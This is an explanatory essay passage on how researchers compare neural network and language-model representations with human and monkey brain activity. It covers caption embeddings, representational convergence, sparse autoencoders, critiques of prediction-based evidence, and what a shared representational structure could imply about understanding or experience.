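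The researchers also worked backwards, training a weighted sum to turn a person's brain activity into an embedding, then searching 3.1 million captions for the one with the closest embedding. That caption often accurately described what the person had seen, although its wording came from the stored captions and not from the brain. Participants only had to judge whether they had seen each picture before, so the brain apparently extracts this information even when people aren't asked to describe what they see.

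*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) concludes that language-model embeddings of captions capture complex information that the brain extracts from what people see. The language model was given only the captions, not the photographs. A person looked at each photograph and decided what was worth mentioning, so some of the match could come from the caption writer's brain.

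*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) partly answers this worry. Machine-written captions often predicted brain activity better than the human captions that earlier researchers had used. But image-captioning systems typically learn from captions that people wrote, so human judgement may still have entered indirectly. The match also varied between language models and was best at their middle layers, so there is no single "language-model representation" of a dog to compare with a brain.

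The comparison also depends on when the brain's activity is measured. According to a reviewer's summary of *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, vision networks best account for the early part of the brain's electrical response to a picture, and language models best account for later parts. A photograph of a dog may therefore produce activity that resembles a vision network's at first and a language model's soon afterwards.

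### Whether large models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks are moving toward the same representation, even if some learn from images and others from text. They reasoned that photographs of dogs and sentences about them both reflect a world in which dogs have more in common with wolves than with cars, so a good enough model of either should recover the same relations. If all capable systems ended up with the same representation, it would matter less which network researchers compared with the brain.

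Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether the same items are most alike in each. Suppose we take the ten pictures closest to a picture of a dog in a vision network, and the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in a language model. If three of the ten captions belong to pictures in the first group, the score is 0.3. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16. That is well above the chance level of about 0.01, but they left open whether the similarity is weak or is strong but obscured by noise.

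Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from one text model into those of another without any matched examples, which would be very unlikely to work if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that widely used measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the similarity in close neighbours remained. Large networks may therefore all place wolves among the closest things to dogs but differ in how far they place either from a car.

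Research on language suggests that brains share some of the representations that networks have in common. In work described by The Transmitter, Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko looked for sentences that different language models represent differently. None of the models matched people's brain responses to those sentences, but they did match brain responses to sentences that the models represented similarly. A representation that many networks share is therefore a better guide to the brain than one found in a single network. However, the networks all learned from text that people wrote, so their similarity may reflect how people describe the world as much as the world itself.

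### Sparse autoencoders and brain scans

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features, to look for a more specific match than shared distances. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of six vision networks. They then used scans from the same collection that Doerig and colleagues used to find, for each voxel, the feature whose activity changed most like the voxel's from picture to picture.

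On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best pair scored 0.76. The average voxel's best match scored 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in its activity. Noise in the scans limits how high these scores can go. The scores are unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 9,000 pictures, even searching 100,000 unrelated features would typically produce a best match of only about 0.05.

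The features that best matched a known face area responded to faces, and agreement was similar for areas that respond to bodies, scenes, words and food. None of these areas is specific to dogs. A voxel also averages over many neurons, so even a perfect match would not show that any single neuron responds as the feature does.

The match also depends on which features the autoencoder lists. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, point out that a list might contain "golden retriever", "various dogs" and "animal scenes" as separate items, without showing how they are related. A voxel that responds to all dogs might best match "golden retriever" if most of the dogs in the photographs were of that breed.

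### High scores without shared mechanisms

In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers, the defender of dedicated cells, and his colleagues argued that networks can predict brain activity well without working as brains do. One reason is that properties of a picture tend to occur together. Suppose the photographs show a dog and a wolf on grass and a car on a road, and a system detects only grass. The distance between the dog and the wolf is then 0, and the distance between either animal and the car is 1. These distances have a correlation of 0.98 with those in system A, although the system doesn't detect animals. High correlations are easy to get with only three items, but adding more photographs doesn't help if the animals are always on grass.

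Yamins and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using random backgrounds. But texture and shape also tend to occur together. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated them by making pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which people usually called a cat and common image networks usually called an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want more experiments like this that change one property at a time, because researchers can't tell from a high score on a large set of ordinary photographs which property produced it.

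The score may also reflect how researchers processed the scans. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that a common way of estimating brain patterns adds false structure to the table of distances. Blood-oxygen responses last several seconds, so the responses to two pictures shown close together overlap, and errors in estimating one affect the other. If pictures of wolves often followed pictures of dogs, the estimated patterns for the two could be related even if the underlying brain activity was not.

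Very different networks can also predict brain activity about equally well. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks on scans of the visual areas V1 to V4. One network, with a separate branch for each area, predicted activity accurately without developing the series of increasingly complex stages that textbooks describe. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* reports that networks trained only to predict brain activity rivalled networks trained to perform visual tasks. If several designs predict the same data, we can't tell from their success which of them the brain resembles.

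A network could predict how a neuron responds to dogs without computing the response as the brain does. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets from a false theory of how they move. They also describe a recent experiment in which networks learned to accurately predict orbits simulated with Newton's laws but failed at related physics tasks, so they had apparently not learned the laws.

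The philosophers of science Grujičić and Illari raise a related objection in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*. They note that researchers often choose a measure of distance for representational similarity analysis without giving a theoretical reason, and that different measures can lead to different conclusions. In system A, for example, the angle between dog and wolf is about 27 degrees. If the wolf's pattern changed to (4,2), the angle would stay the same but the distance from the dog would rise from 1 to 2.8. Neither measure can show whether this makes the wolf less like a dog, because that depends on whether the rest of the system uses the strength of the activity or only its proportions.

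### Better models and worse matches

If brains and networks were converging on the same representation, more capable networks should predict brain activity better. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports an exception. In the brain's language network, the distances between words in GloVe, a simple 2014 system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, matched brain activity better than the distances in much more powerful models trained only on text. The comparison may have favoured GloVe, because the team that collected the scans had used it to choose the words. All the matches were weak, and the best model, trained on both images and text, reached a correlation of only 0.10.

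In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as image networks became more accurate, they became worse at predicting activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision networks. As the networks and their training data grew, their behaviour continued to become more like people's, but their match with neural recordings levelled off.

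Scale may still help in some cases. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) cites work by Raugel and colleagues, who systematically varied one family of vision networks and found that network size, the amount of training data and the kind of images all affected similarity to the brain. The correlation that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 may have held because their networks were still poor at the task. Once a network recognises dogs as well as a person does, further improvement may come from using details that people ignore.

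### Replies to the critics

James DiCarlo, who worked on the 2014 experiment, and several colleagues replied to Bowers in 2023 that the failures he lists are useful tests for the next networks, not a reason to abandon the approach. They want researchers to combine such tests with brain recordings in a shared set of benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a way to state hypotheses about the brain, so one network's failure refutes only the hypothesis it represents. This is reasonable, but it also means that a network's success supports its hypothesis only if rival networks do worse.

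Some of the failures have also become less severe. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google tested a very large vision network on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They reported that the network followed shape instead of texture in 87% of its decisions, compared with about 96% for people. Relying on texture is therefore no longer a good example of how all networks differ from people, although a network that makes the same choices as people might reach them in another way.

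Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Transmitter that she finds the similarity between networks and brains astonishing because nothing required the networks to work like brains. Engineers trained them only to recognise images. This suggests that the match is meaningful, but it doesn't show how deep the match goes, because any systems that recognise images well may have to be alike in some ways.

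Interventions can show more than comparisons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network that predicted the activity of neurons in V4 to design new images for monkeys. Some of these images made chosen neurons more active than any natural picture had, so the network must have captured something about what makes these neurons respond, even to pictures very unlike those it was trained on. Grujičić and Illari accept this as progress in controlling neurons, but point out that the experiment did not trace how the neurons' activity contributes to recognition. Activity above the normal range may also not reflect how the neurons usually work.

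In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love converted recorded brain activity into activations, used these to replace the activations in one layer of a network, and checked whether the network still identified the picture. Activity from every visual area they tested worked best in the network's later layers. Bashivan and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, had matched the visual area V4 to a middle layer. Grujičić and Illari conclude from this conflict that networks have improved the prediction and control of brain activity but do not yet explain how the brain recognises objects.

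A network can still provide a precise hypothesis about the brain. Serre and Pavlick suggest one based on language models, in which adding the same vector to the representations of different words can make the model produce their opposites or Spanish translations. If brains organise concepts similarly, the difference between the patterns for "dog" and "puppy" should resemble the difference between those for "cat" and "kitten". Researchers could test this in one group of people, then try to predict the pattern for "foal" from the pattern for "horse" in another group. They would have to control for size and appearance, since young animals are smaller than adults.

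### From a shared arrangement to a mind

Suppose researchers found that the distances between representations of thousands of animals were the same in a language model as in a person's brain, and that the match survived every control. This would be very good evidence that the two organise information about animals in the same way. It could help explain why they confuse the same animals, and why learning something about dogs changes both their predictions about wolves.

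To conclude that the model understands what a dog is, we would also have to assume that understanding means having information organised in this way and using it to answer questions and draw inferences. Many people would accept something like this, but others think understanding requires contact with actual dogs, or the ability to deal with a growling dog. Both sides could accept the same table of distances, so it can't settle the disagreement. Even on the first view, researchers would have to check that the model uses the information.

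*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* describes evidence that the more similar people judge two things to be, the more similar the patterns of brain activity they produce tend to be. If two dogs look almost alike to someone, they probably produce similar patterns in that person's brain. Comparing these patterns is a reasonable way to study the structure of experience in people, because we already know that people have experiences. To infer that a network experiences anything because its patterns have the same structure, one would have to assume that any system with this structure has the experiences that go with it in people.

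That assumption is very strong. Someone could mark three points on a card for "dog", "wolf" and "car", at exactly the distances found in a person's brain, and few people would think the card experiences anything. A defender could require the system to produce the states itself and use them to guide what it does, which excludes the card but might include a network. Others would add that the system must be alive, or must have feedback loops like those in the brain. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, which a table of distances can't provide. A poor match also wouldn't show that experience was absent, since an octopus might arrange dogs, wolves and cars differently from a person and still experience them.
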